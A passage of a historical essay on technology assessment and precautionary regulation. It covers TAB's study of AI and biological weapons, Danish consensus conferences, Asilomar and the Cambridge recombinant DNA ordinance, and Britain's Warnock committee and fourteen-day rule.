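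The most ambitious of these reports examines whether AI could help people make biological weapons. The Bundestag's defence committee proposed the subject, and TAB worked on it from September 2024 to April 2026, according to EPTA's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, an entry in the network's project database. The research committee accepted the report on 8 July 2026 and discussed it in public the same day. TAB's *Biotechnology and artificial intelligence*, a summary in English, says that the evidence does not settle whether AI substantially lowers the barriers to making such weapons. TAB judged it unlikely, on current data, that AI does so for people with little or no specialist knowledge.

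That judgement draws on two kinds of experiment with different results. On written questions about biology, several newer language models score well above human experts, and students with little background in the subject sometimes approached or exceeded expert level when they used several models together. In the first large trial in a real laboratory, undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience attempted basic steps in making a relatively simple virus, and language models helped them no more than ordinary internet tools did. The laboratory trial deserves more weight, because knowing an answer is different from being able to do the work. But it used models from mid-2025, which were about a year old when the committee accepted the report, and TAB acknowledges that newer models or more experienced users might do better.

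Because the risk may change quickly, TAB suggests an "if-then" strategy. A panel of experts would regularly reassess the danger, and the government would tighten or relax its precautions in response. This resembles Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. TAB also proposes mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, regardless of which AI model the customer had used, and possibly controlled access to the most powerful models for designing biological molecules. The assessment was partly ahead of deployment. Chatbots were already in general use when it began, but laboratories that can develop a biological agent with little human help would still take a great deal of money and expertise to build.

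TAB has begun to use generative AI, which might reduce the time its studies take. In *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*, Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) describe trials in which a language model picked out emerging topics from large collections of news and social media posts. They worry that such tools could narrow the range of views TAB considers and make it dependent on companies whose interests differ from its own. Faster research would shorten only part of the process, since the parties must still agree on a topic beforehand and accept the report afterwards.

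TAB has more often been early with technologies that develop slowly. Its fusion study appeared ten months late, but no commercial fusion power station existed anywhere, and the study found that fusion was unlikely to contribute much to Germany's climate targets in the foreseeable future. In 2025 TAB also reported on gene drives, which nobody had yet released into the wild. A gene drive spreads a genetic change through a wild population and could help control invasive species or diseases carried by insects. TAB warned that the environmental effects might be irreversible and called for controllable systems, sound risk testing and clear approval conditions.

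## Denmark's consensus conferences

In the mid-1980s Denmark's parliament, Folketinget, set up the Danish Board of Technology. The American, German and French offices left the writing of assessments to experts or politicians, but the Board often gave the job to about fifteen people with no special knowledge of the subject. They questioned experts in public and wrote a joint report. This procedure is called a consensus conference, an American term that originally meant a meeting of specialists, often on a medical question. The Board held its first such conference in 1987 and 22 more by 2003, on subjects including food irradiation, private cars, fishing and road pricing, according to the list in Seifert's *Local steps in an international career* (2006).

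The Board was also unusually independent of parliament. It began as a temporary body and became permanent under a 1995 act. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that later abolished the Board, reprints that act in full. Parliament and the government could suggest subjects, but the Board's governors decided what to study, and no member of parliament could be a governor. The act let the Board choose its methods, with a preference for those that directly involve individual members of the public in the assessment.

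### From recruitment to report

The Board expected a conference to take about twelve months to organise, according to Marris and Joly's *Between Consensus and Citizens* (1999). A management committee first defined the subject. The organisers then recruited volunteers, either at random or to get a mixed group, and avoided anyone politically active on the issue. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the format, gives the usual panel size as 12 to 16 people.

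The panel spent two weekends preparing. Its members read background material and heard introductory talks from speakers the committee had chosen. By the end of the second weekend, they had written their questions and picked experts from the committee's list to answer them.

The conference took place on the third weekend. For two days the panel questioned the experts in front of an audience usually made up of journalists and interested parties. It then withdrew for about 24 hours to write its conclusions and recommendations. Members had to reach agreement by discussion, without majority votes or bargaining. The short deadline limited outsiders' chances to influence the text, but also gave the panel little time to check what the experts had said. The panel presented its report in public, and the report then went to parliament.

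According to the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences*, members of parliament could ask for a conference several months before they had to deal with an issue, so that they would have the panel's views in time. This partly answered the repeated complaints about the American office's lateness.

### Gene technology in 1987

The first conference dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Drug companies could already make insulin and growth hormone with genetically engineered organisms, but engineered crops would not reach the world market on a large scale until 1996. In Denmark, a developer had applied for approval of an engineered plant. The environmental group Noah expected several more applications in 1987, including one for a sugar beet that could survive pesticides.

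Parliament was then considering a proposal by the education minister, Bertel Haarder, to spend 500 million kroner on biotechnology research over four years. The proposal, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (November 1986), included livestock among its eight subject areas and set no limit on experiments with animals. In its report of 7 May 1987, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (1987), the research committee added that the programme could not pay for genetic manipulation of humans or higher animals, and that any work on higher animals had to stay at the level of cells. Two weeks later parliament adopted the programme by 103 votes to 6.

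Accounts of the Danish method often credit the panel with this restriction, but the parliamentary papers support a weaker claim. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology*, a British teaching text, for instance, finds "unequivocal effects" on Danish policy and lists genetic modification among its examples.

The panel may have met too late to inform the committee, which had agreed on the restriction by 7 May. In the final debate on 21 May, recorded in Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987), a speaker said the Board had just held the conference. The committee acknowledged letters from an engineers' society and from Noah but did not mention a panel.

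Members also had other reasons for the restriction. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, said it came about partly because members had had time to discuss the matter. She described countless meetings around the country where the thought of "fantasy animals" had terrified audiences. The committee's chairman said nobody needed to fear any longer that the programme would produce such creatures.

The speaker who brought up the conference, Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the small Left Socialist party, used it to argue against the whole programme. She said the participants had agreed only about their doubts, not about gene technology itself, after researchers and industry representatives had left many of their questions unanswered. She wanted a public debate before parliament spent any money. Her party was one of the two that voted against the programme.

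Denmark was already cautious about gene technology before the panel met. In the summer of 1986, parliament prohibited the release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment, though the environment minister could approve a release "in special cases", as The Scientist reported in *Danes Ban Genetic Release*. Toft (1996), in *Denmark*, calls the law a virtual ban and attributes it to the heated public debate of the mid-1980s. The funding restriction of 1987 went further, because the law did not settle which experiments the state should pay for. But the same parliament made both decisions within a year, under pressure from the same public debate, and it might well have restricted funding without a panel.

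The panel probably added support for a restriction that many members already wanted. The restriction applied only to one programme's grants and did not stop anyone from doing the same experiments with other funding.

The Board itself gained more clearly from the vote. Parliament put it in charge of 3 million kroner for public information and technology assessment in 1987, with 6 million to follow in 1988 and further increases after that. Toft says the information campaign, which ran until 1990, was set up because legislation alone could not create public trust. In 1991 Denmark relaxed its ban on releases in response to a European directive.

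### Gene therapy in 1995

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. Doctors first tested it on people in 1990, and the Danish Board of Technology expected more than 100 tests worldwide in 1995. On 22 September that year, the Board opened a four-day conference on the subject in a Copenhagen theatre. The Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) sets out the questions, including the risks, the cost, whether future generations could inherit the changes, and whether Denmark should allow the treatment.

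This subject was narrower than the one in 1987, and the panel could give parliament a more usable answer. The timing was also good, because the treatment was still experimental and parliament had yet to make its main decisions about it. As in 1987, the panel's conclusions were only advisory.

The conference also showed how much a panel depends on its witnesses. Experts told the members that patents could not cover medical treatments, an answer based on Danish practice. The fifteen members had a day to write their report, so they could hardly check whether this was also true in other countries where companies were developing gene therapies.

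### Did members of parliament listen?

The method's influence is hard to judge from single conferences, because a panel is only one of many voices in a public debate. Simon Joss, who studied the conferences in the 1990s, therefore combined a postal survey of members of the Danish parliament with in-depth interviews. His paper *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998) also reports a representative opinion poll on whether the public was aware of the conferences.

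Joss concluded that public participation helps elected institutions assess technology but does not replace their own assessment, and that it is more likely to be effective where it connects with a strong and articulate civil society. The events of 1987 fit the second conclusion. Marris and Joly point out that campaign groups had started a public debate about gene technology before the Board held its conference, so members of parliament already had a reason to care what a panel thought.

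A survey like this is good evidence of whether reports reach legislators and whether legislators value them. It is weaker evidence that a report changed anyone's vote, because a member who welcomes a panel's advice may already have agreed with it. Joss had also co-edited a book on consensus conferences in 1995 and was close to the people who promoted them. Such closeness was typical of the field, and Seifert quotes the social scientist Steve Rayner's complaint that organisers, or researchers already committed to the methods, carry out almost all evaluations of public participation.

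### Size, framing and the duty to answer

Fifteen people cannot statistically represent a country. An opinion poll of 15 randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, and the Danish panels consisted of volunteers. Defenders reply that the purpose is to learn what people think after they have heard the evidence and argued about it, which a poll cannot measure. In *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, Lars Klüver (1998) of the Danish Board of Technology makes this case using a 1992 panel on genetically engineered and other "technological" animals. He describes lay people as "open-minded, responsible and pragmatic" when they can make up their minds on their own terms. In his view, they do the job as well as an ethicist and have a political credibility that a single academic can never have.

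Klüver's reply is convincing about the quality of the discussion, but less convincing about whether parliament should follow the result. The Board normally held only one conference on a subject, so nobody could tell whether another fifteen people would have reached the same conclusion.

Other critics focus on the organisers. The panel writes its own questions, but by then a committee has defined the subject, chosen the speakers for the preparatory weekends and drawn up the list of experts. The sociologist Derrick Purdue, whom Marris and Joly quote, asked who decides "what the issues are" and what counts as relevant knowledge. He and others argued that the procedure reinforces the division between experts and lay people it is supposed to break down, and makes non-scientific objections look less legitimate.

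A French conference on genetically modified food in June 1998 gave the critics a good example. The government had announced it at the same press conference at which it approved the growing of a modified maize, and campaigners objected that the public was debating a decision already made. The parliamentary office, OPECST, organised the conference in only six months. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares it with a Swiss conference on electricity held a month earlier, and finds that how democratic such an event is depends heavily on how the organisers first frame the issue.

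Panels can still resist the framing once the hearing begins. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, studied a May 2003 Danish conference on environmental economics, which puts a monetary value on things like clean air. The citizens made the economists defend assumptions that the whole profession shared. Blok suggests the economists did this badly because they had not reflected on their own values. This is a better result than the critics' account would predict, but a panel can only challenge the assumptions behind its assigned subject and cannot choose a different subject.

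Purdue also asked whether anyone has to pay attention to the result. In Denmark, the act of 1995 required the Board to report to parliament every year but did not require parliament or the government to answer a panel. Supporters accept that the reports should not be binding, and *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) describes lay panels as a complement to existing institutions. It would be hard to justify making elected members obey fifteen volunteers, but a duty to publish reasons for accepting or rejecting the panels' recommendations would be much milder, and would have made their influence easier to trace.

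### The British copy of 1994

Britain tried the method in November 1994, though Parliament was not expecting the result. The Science Museum in London hosted a conference on plant biotechnology, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, paid for it. The organisers hoped the report would influence policymakers, according to a preview in Times Higher Education, *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses* (1994).

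The procedure worked much as it did in Denmark. The 16 panel members included a road sweeper, an airline pilot, a retired engineer and a school student, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. Over two weekends they settled on seven questions. They then spent three days discussing these in public with experts, including a seed company's representative, a Greenpeace campaigner and a member of the committee that controlled releases of engineered organisms. Afterwards the panel wrote an eight-page report without outside help.

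The timing was better than at most of the conferences that copied the Danish model. Engineered crops were not yet sold in large quantities worldwide, and the subject had not attracted the media attention and public anxiety of later years. A government that wanted to know what citizens would accept could have found out easily at that stage.

The responses were polite but committed no one to a change in policy. Times Higher Education reported that the research council's chief executive congratulated the panel and said the council would take its findings into account when discussing funding. Anne Campbell, a Labour member of parliament, said that Parliament might learn something from the conference's non-adversarial methods. Genetically modified crops became a national controversy a few years later, and in 2003 the government organised a much larger public debate.

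The British case suggests that a competent organiser can reproduce the conference fairly easily, but not the audience that gives it influence. Britain also lacked the lively public debate that had preceded the Danish conference of 1987, so either difference could explain the weaker response. Joss's findings suggest that both matter.

Many other countries copied the method. Seifert lists 33 Danish-style conferences outside Denmark between 1993 and 2005, and 58% of them dealt with biotechnology, compared with about 22% in Denmark. Marris and Joly suspect that many governments wanted a way out of a political deadlock more than an early public debate. The method was designed for technologies at an early stage, but when eight countries held their first consensus conference on genetically modified food between 1996 and 1999, companies had already developed the crops and begun to sell them.

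### Abolition by agreement

The Board lost its grant despite the method's success abroad. On 15 November 2011 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed to raise a reserve for research spending by 300 million kroner, to 986 million, and to pay for part of the increase by ending the Board's grant. The grant was 10.5 million kroner in 2011, about 3.5% of the increase.

The bill that followed in February 2012 contained no criticism of the Board's work. In *Svar på L 79* (2012), one of his written answers on the bill, the research minister, Morten Østergaard, told the parliamentary committee that the closure was a matter of budget priorities. The heads of other European assessment offices had already protested through their network, EPTA. Their open letter to the president of the parliament called the news very surprising and credited the Board with a leading role in the field (EPTA, 2011).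 The Board's defenders also argued that closing it would save less than it appeared to, because the Board brought money into Denmark and won about 70% of the European Union grants it applied for.

As with the American office in 1995, the sum was trivial and the institution had few defenders. The rule that kept members of parliament off the Board may be one reason it had so few. The rule shielded the Board from party interference, but it also meant that, unlike in Germany, no party had a member who helped run it.

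In January 2012 the Board proposed continuing as a foundation that would earn its own income and use it for the public good. Østergaard supported the plan but refused a fixed state grant, because it would have defeated the purpose of the closure. He also rejected the Board's request for a special fund for assessments. Parliament and the parties could buy the foundation's services under ordinary public purchasing rules.

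The foundation took over on 20 June 2012 and kept the name. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes it in its first months, listing nine project managers and an expected turnover of about 9 million kroner for the year. Before the change, outside income had come mainly from local and regional authorities, government agencies, the European Commission and the European Parliament. The staff planned to work more for decision-makers other than the Danish parliament, and on problems in which technology played a smaller part. They could still organise a consensus conference, but the foundation first had to find someone to pay for it, whereas the old Board's governors had been able to call one whenever they thought the public should discuss a technology.

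## Recombinant DNA in the United States, 1973 to 1987

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In 1973, fourteen years before Denmark's first consensus conference debated gene technology, some of the scientists developing it began to fear that bacteria with new genes, for instance from viruses that cause cancer in animals, might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

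The danger was plausible because the experiments used *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem, and a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University took it up. The committee's open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974.

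The letter's eleven signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would hold up worthwhile research.

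Nobody could enforce the request. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. The field's small size probably helped. Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do such work.

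### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 140 scientists attended, most of them molecular biologists, along with a few lawyers, journalists and officials. There had "as yet been no practical application" of the technique, according to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), so the participants were judging it about as early as anyone could.

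The participants agreed to end the pause and sort experiments into four classes of risk, with stricter containment for each higher class. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now saw no danger, heckled, saying that nobody could measure the risks. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that most participants accepted restrictions because they expected the federal government to impose harsher ones otherwise.

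The organisers kept the agenda narrow. They left out biological weapons, which a recent treaty had banned. The Soviet Union had nevertheless secretly begun a weapons programme, and Cobb says members of its delegation were involved. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch (2025), says the meeting also excluded human genetic intervention and dealt with "the means, not the ends". The biologist Robert Sinsheimer made a similar complaint in 1975, according to the French campaign group Inf'OGM (2025).

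The participants did not discuss money either. Two signatories of the letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had applied for a patent on the basic technique in 1974. Berg was horrified when he learned of the application a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out then, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, 23 months after the letter. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, made up mostly of biomedical researchers, had drafted them from the Asilomar conclusions. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the safest experiments to P4 for the most dangerous. They also required biological containment, which meant using strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to people. They prohibited five kinds of experiment, including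 any release of an engineered organism into the environment.

NIH made compliance with its guidelines a condition of its research grants. From 1978 the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that took NIH money for such research, even experiments NIH had not funded. Private companies did not depend on these grants, so the guidelines did not bind them. Congress considered legislation but never passed any.

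### The Cambridge review board

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one of the most densely populated cities in the country. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classifieds without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June a newspaper article about the quarrel reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the parking problem. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes him as a populist who had long used planning disputes to put pressure on the universities.

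The Cambridge city council held its first hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines. At a second hearing, on 7 July, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Science for the People, whose *Current Opinion* reported the moratorium vote, was a left-wing group of scientists that had been demanding a public say since before Asilomar.

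The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members and explained his choices in the City of Cambridge's 1976 letter announcing the board. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists. The issue had reached the city because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already made up their minds.

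He instead appointed residents, including a structural engineer, a nun from a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse and an infectious disease physician. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, chaired the eight-person board when it reported. According to the local newspaper Cambridge Day, none of the members had experience of biological research. One of them, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was already connected to the dispute through his ties to Science for the People.

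The board met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Later Danish panels questioned their experts in public for only two days. The Cambridge board could also hire its own consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports, so it was better able to check what witnesses told it.

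In January 1977 the board unanimously told the council that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Its members had asked for proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". No evidence about unknown hazards could literally meet that standard, and they settled for extra precautions. Like the scientists at Asilomar, they set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which they considered outside their task. But they insisted that people outside the scientific establishment should help weigh the risks and benefits.

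Vellucci wanted to extend the moratorium by 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30, as Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually*. On 7 February 1977, seven months after the moratorium began, the council adopted nearly all the board's recommendations by nine votes to none, with even Vellucci voting in favour.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines law for everyone in the city and added further rules. Institutions had to train their staff, put a community representative on their safety committees and test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics. They also had to try to find out whether laboratory bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. P3 experiments required specially weakened organisms, and the city banned anything more hazardous. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee reviewed every proposal and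 inspected laboratories. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratories.

The ordinance also required researchers in Cambridge to get the city committee's approval before using a lower containment level for an experiment, even if NIH later relaxed its guidelines to allow that level.

These rules restricted research within the city, but some of the work moved elsewhere. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), another signatory of the 1974 letter, complained that the city had forbidden work that was "legal by NIH". Until Harvard finished its laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT, in New York or farther away. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, fearing delay, took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre.

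### Why a city could bind Harvard

Massachusetts law had long allowed cities to "remove or prevent" causes of sickness. Vellucci and his colleagues treated recombinant DNA as a public health problem, which brought it under this law. NIH's authority depended on its grants, but the city could regulate any laboratory within its limits, whoever paid for the research.

Harvard wanted Congress to put the standards under federal control, and a House bill offered a compromise, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Congress passed nothing, so no federal law overrode Cambridge's ordinance. In the mid-1980s, Massachusetts's highest court strengthened the city's position in a case about toxic chemicals. It ruled that federal legislation did not prevent a city from adopting stricter health rules, and that health authorities did not have to give reasons for them.

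The same power let the city regulate companies. When Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, applied to open a laboratory in 1980, its inquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its own ordinance two years earlier. Biogen helped negotiate a new one, which the council passed eight to one in April 1981. The new rules covered industrial production, which uses far larger volumes of bacteria than research does, and required an annual inspection instead of the proposed annual permit review.

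Biogen wanted rules that would not change after it had spent millions of dollars on a building. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, had no such assurance when it tried to open next to Cambridge in Somerville, because Somerville had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and one alderman asked how people there should feel if scientists themselves had found the technology frightening five years earlier. The city refused a permit. After a difficult time in Boston, the company settled in Cambridge in 1982.

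Scheffler concludes that biotechnology firms came to prefer strict but settled rules to uncertainty. By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had passed their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research. The rules clearly did not drive the industry away, but there is less evidence that they attracted it. Biogen's advisers cared most about being close to Harvard and MIT, and many Californian firms prospered in towns with laxer rules.

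### Looser guidelines and the first outdoor release

NIH was soon under pressure to relax its guidelines. In December 1977 it held a public meeting on the question, which drew an overflow crowd (Carlson and Goldhaber, *Recombinant DNA*, 1977). By then specialists in infectious disease almost all agreed that K12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could not colonise a healthy gut or become dangerous by picking up a piece of foreign DNA. In tests, engineered bacteria usually lost out to their unaltered relatives. Some evidence also suggested that similar recombination happened in nature. Some of the scientists who had raised the alarm now thought they had exaggerated the danger.

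The evidence about K12 was good grounds for relaxing the rules on laboratory work, where the worry was that a weakened strain might escape by accident. But the revision of December 1978 also let the NIH director make exceptions to the ban on releasing organisms outdoors, and that evidence had little bearing on organisms meant to survive in a field. The director suggested that clearer standards for these exceptions might follow, but they never did, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985).

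That case concerned the "ice-minus" bacterium. Some bacteria that live on plants cause frost to form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, altered such bacteria to stop them from doing this, and hoped the altered bacteria would displace the natural ones and protect crops. In September 1982 they asked NIH for permission to treat potatoes, tomatoes and beans at six sites. Bacteria with a similar mutation already existed in nature, but no one had yet deliberately released an engineered organism in an NIH-approved experiment.

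Members of the advisory committee raised questions about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall, then voted seven to five to recommend approval. The director postponed the decision. The scientists submitted a new plan for a single site. The committee supported it by 19 votes to none in April 1983, and the director approved it that June.

Three environmental groups and two individuals sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. In May 1984, a week before the experiment was due to start, a judge blocked it, and the appeals court upheld that decision in February 1985. NIH had named the spread of engineered organisms as a hazard in its own 1976 environmental study. Yet the committee's minutes contained only one sentence on whether the bacteria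 might leave the test plot, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. According to this sentence, few living cells would travel and natural processes would limit their survival, but the committee had not considered what those few might do.

The court required NIH to assess the experiment's risks properly before it went ahead, but did not find the experiment dangerous. It also lifted the lower court's ban on approving other releases. A House subcommittee had warned in 1984 that the NIH committee lacked the expertise and jurisdiction to judge environmental hazards, so the committee's unanimous vote is weak evidence that the experiment was safe.

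The Environmental Protection Agency also began to license outdoor tests of altered bacteria under the pesticide law, and a federal court upheld one of its permits in March 1986 (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). Researchers released ice-minus bacteria on test plots in California in 1987, more than four years after Lindow and Panopoulos had applied. The engineered crops that followed caused a much larger dispute in Europe.

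### Two readings of Asilomar

Admirers and critics of Asilomar agree on much of what happened. *Pathogen Security*, an article on laboratory safety, praises the scientists for avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first and for choosing guidelines that are easy to update as knowledge improves. In 1978, that flexibility let NIH quickly drop precautions that no longer seemed necessary. The danger was that NIH could also make outdoor releases possible without deciding how to judge them.

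Critics see the avoidance of legislation as the problem. Berg himself later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers had feared a public debate would place "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the conference's main legacy as an approach in which scientists govern themselves, and argues that this may secure their autonomy for a while but has bred distrust in the long run.

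The Cambridge review is the best test of Berg's fear. A public body with the power to ban the research heard evidence at length and allowed the work to proceed with modest additional rules. Congress might have been less patient, but the scientists had less reason to fear an informed public than they thought. They still deserve credit for pausing their own work when nobody could have forced them to.

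### The fiftieth anniversary

In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers invited social scientists, artists, Indigenous organisations and many young researchers as well as biologists. The participants published 27 "entreaties" rather than trying to agree on one statement, and each entreaty needed the support of only a tenth of those attending.

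Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that this weakened the outcome. In 1975 the scientists promised to restrict their own work, and NIH could turn that promise into rules. The entreaties are mostly requests for other people to act, so they leave a regulator with no commitment to enforce. Cobb, who took part, defends them as a beginning, since the meeting had far broader aims than the one in 1975. He also notes that nobody there debated gene drives or the genetic modification of human embryos.

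One entreaty, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, applies the Asilomar model to AI. It proposes "data access levels" for AI models used in biology, based on laboratory containment levels, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological molecules. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes a case the participants discussed, in which the developers of Evo 2, an AI model that generates genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

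A voluntary pause would be much harder to keep under these conditions. Genetic tools are now cheap and widely available, and Michigan Public (2025) reported doubts at the time of the anniversary that a meeting like the original could happen again. Cobb thinks societies should debate a technology before it becomes commercial, and that for AI it is already too late to do much to restrict development. Cambridge is a partial counterexample, because it wrote its 1981 ordinance for companies that investors were already backing. But Biogen had not yet built its laboratory there and needed the city's permission to do so.

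## Embryo research and mitochondrial donation in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory and place the embryo in the uterus, was born in July 1978. The British government waited until July 1982 to set up a committee of inquiry into the new techniques, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The other fifteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and a biologist who studied mammalian embryos. Two years later, *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Warnock, 1984) recommended that IVF continue under licence. Warnock later recalled that ministers had wanted advice on whether to permit IVF at all, but by then a ban would have taken an existing treatment away from infertile couples.

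The committee was in a better position to judge embryo research. IVF often produces more embryos than a patient needs, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones. They could not yet keep a human embryo alive for two weeks, so the committee could set a limit before anyone reached it.

### Why fourteen days

Many people told the committee that a human embryo has the same right to life as a child, while others regarded it as a collection of cells with no claim to protection. The members considered how an embryo should be treated, but declined to say when a person begins. They agreed that the embryo deserved some legal protection, and most thought medical benefits could justify strictly controlled research.

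Embryos develop continuously, so the Warnock Committee could not decide from biology alone where research should stop. It still wanted a precise limit, to calm public anxiety. The British Medical Association suggested 14 days. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists preferred 17, when the nervous system begins to develop. Some people argued that only pain mattered, which pointed to a limit no earlier than 22 or 23 days, when the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close.

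The committee chose 14 days because a line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about day 15. This is the latest stage at which an embryo can still become identical twins, so the committee took it as the start of an individual's development. Warnock also preferred a number of days to a stage of growth because she thought it would be clear and easy to apply consistently, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 Day Rule*. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying, "Everyone can count up to 14." An inspector can check dates in a laboratory's records without judging what an embryo looks like.

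Three of the sixteen members opposed all research on embryos. Four more would have allowed it only on embryos left over from treatment, so the members backed the proposal to let scientists create embryos for research by only nine to seven. Some objectors feared a "slippery slope" towards routine and less valuable experiments.

### From report to criminal law

The report had no legal force, and Parliament nearly banned the research that the report recommended allowing. When the House of Lords debated it on 31 October 1984, the Marquess of Reading argued that the morality of embryo research depended on what an embryo is, a question the committee had set aside (Hansard, 1984). In 1985 Enoch Powell, a member of the House of Commons, introduced a bill to ban embryo research. It won a large majority at its first main vote and failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time.

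Parliament passed the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act* in 1990, six years after the report. Under the Act, no licence can allow anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Act presumes that this happens within 14 days of the mixing of egg and sperm, not counting time in storage. Doing something that no licence can permit carries up to ten years in prison, and doing unlicensed work that could have been licensed carries up to two. These offences took effect in August 1991, thirteen years after the first IVF birth.

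The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the first body of its kind in the world according to LaTourelle's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*. Warnock's committee had considered a licensing authority by far its most urgent recommendation, because nothing else it proposed would work without one. The committee wanted the authority to have a lay chair and inspectors, and to require a separate licence for each research project. The British law applied to both private clinics and public laboratories, whereas the American guidelines on recombinant DNA had bound only institutions that took federal money.

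### A treatment that waited for permission

Parliament had the chance to decide whether to allow mitochondrial donation before anyone had used it as a treatment. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have their own small amount of DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause muscle weakness, blindness, heart disease and early death, and there is no cure. About one baby in 5,000 is born with such a disorder, according to *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025).

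Nearly all of a person's genes are in the cell nucleus, separate from the mitochondria. Doctors can therefore replace the nuclear DNA in a donor's healthy egg with the mother's. In maternal spindle transfer, they do this before fertilisation. In pronuclear transfer, they fertilise both eggs first and then move the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg. The child gets nuclear DNA from the two parents and mitochondrial DNA mostly from the donor, though a few of the mother's mitochondria are usually transferred too.

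The Catholic bishops of England and Wales (CBCEW) object to the name in *A note on "mitochondrial donation"*, which correctly points out that doctors transfer the nuclear DNA, not the mitochondria. Pronuclear transfer also uses up a donor's fertilised egg, which is a serious objection for anyone who thinks life is inviolable from fertilisation.

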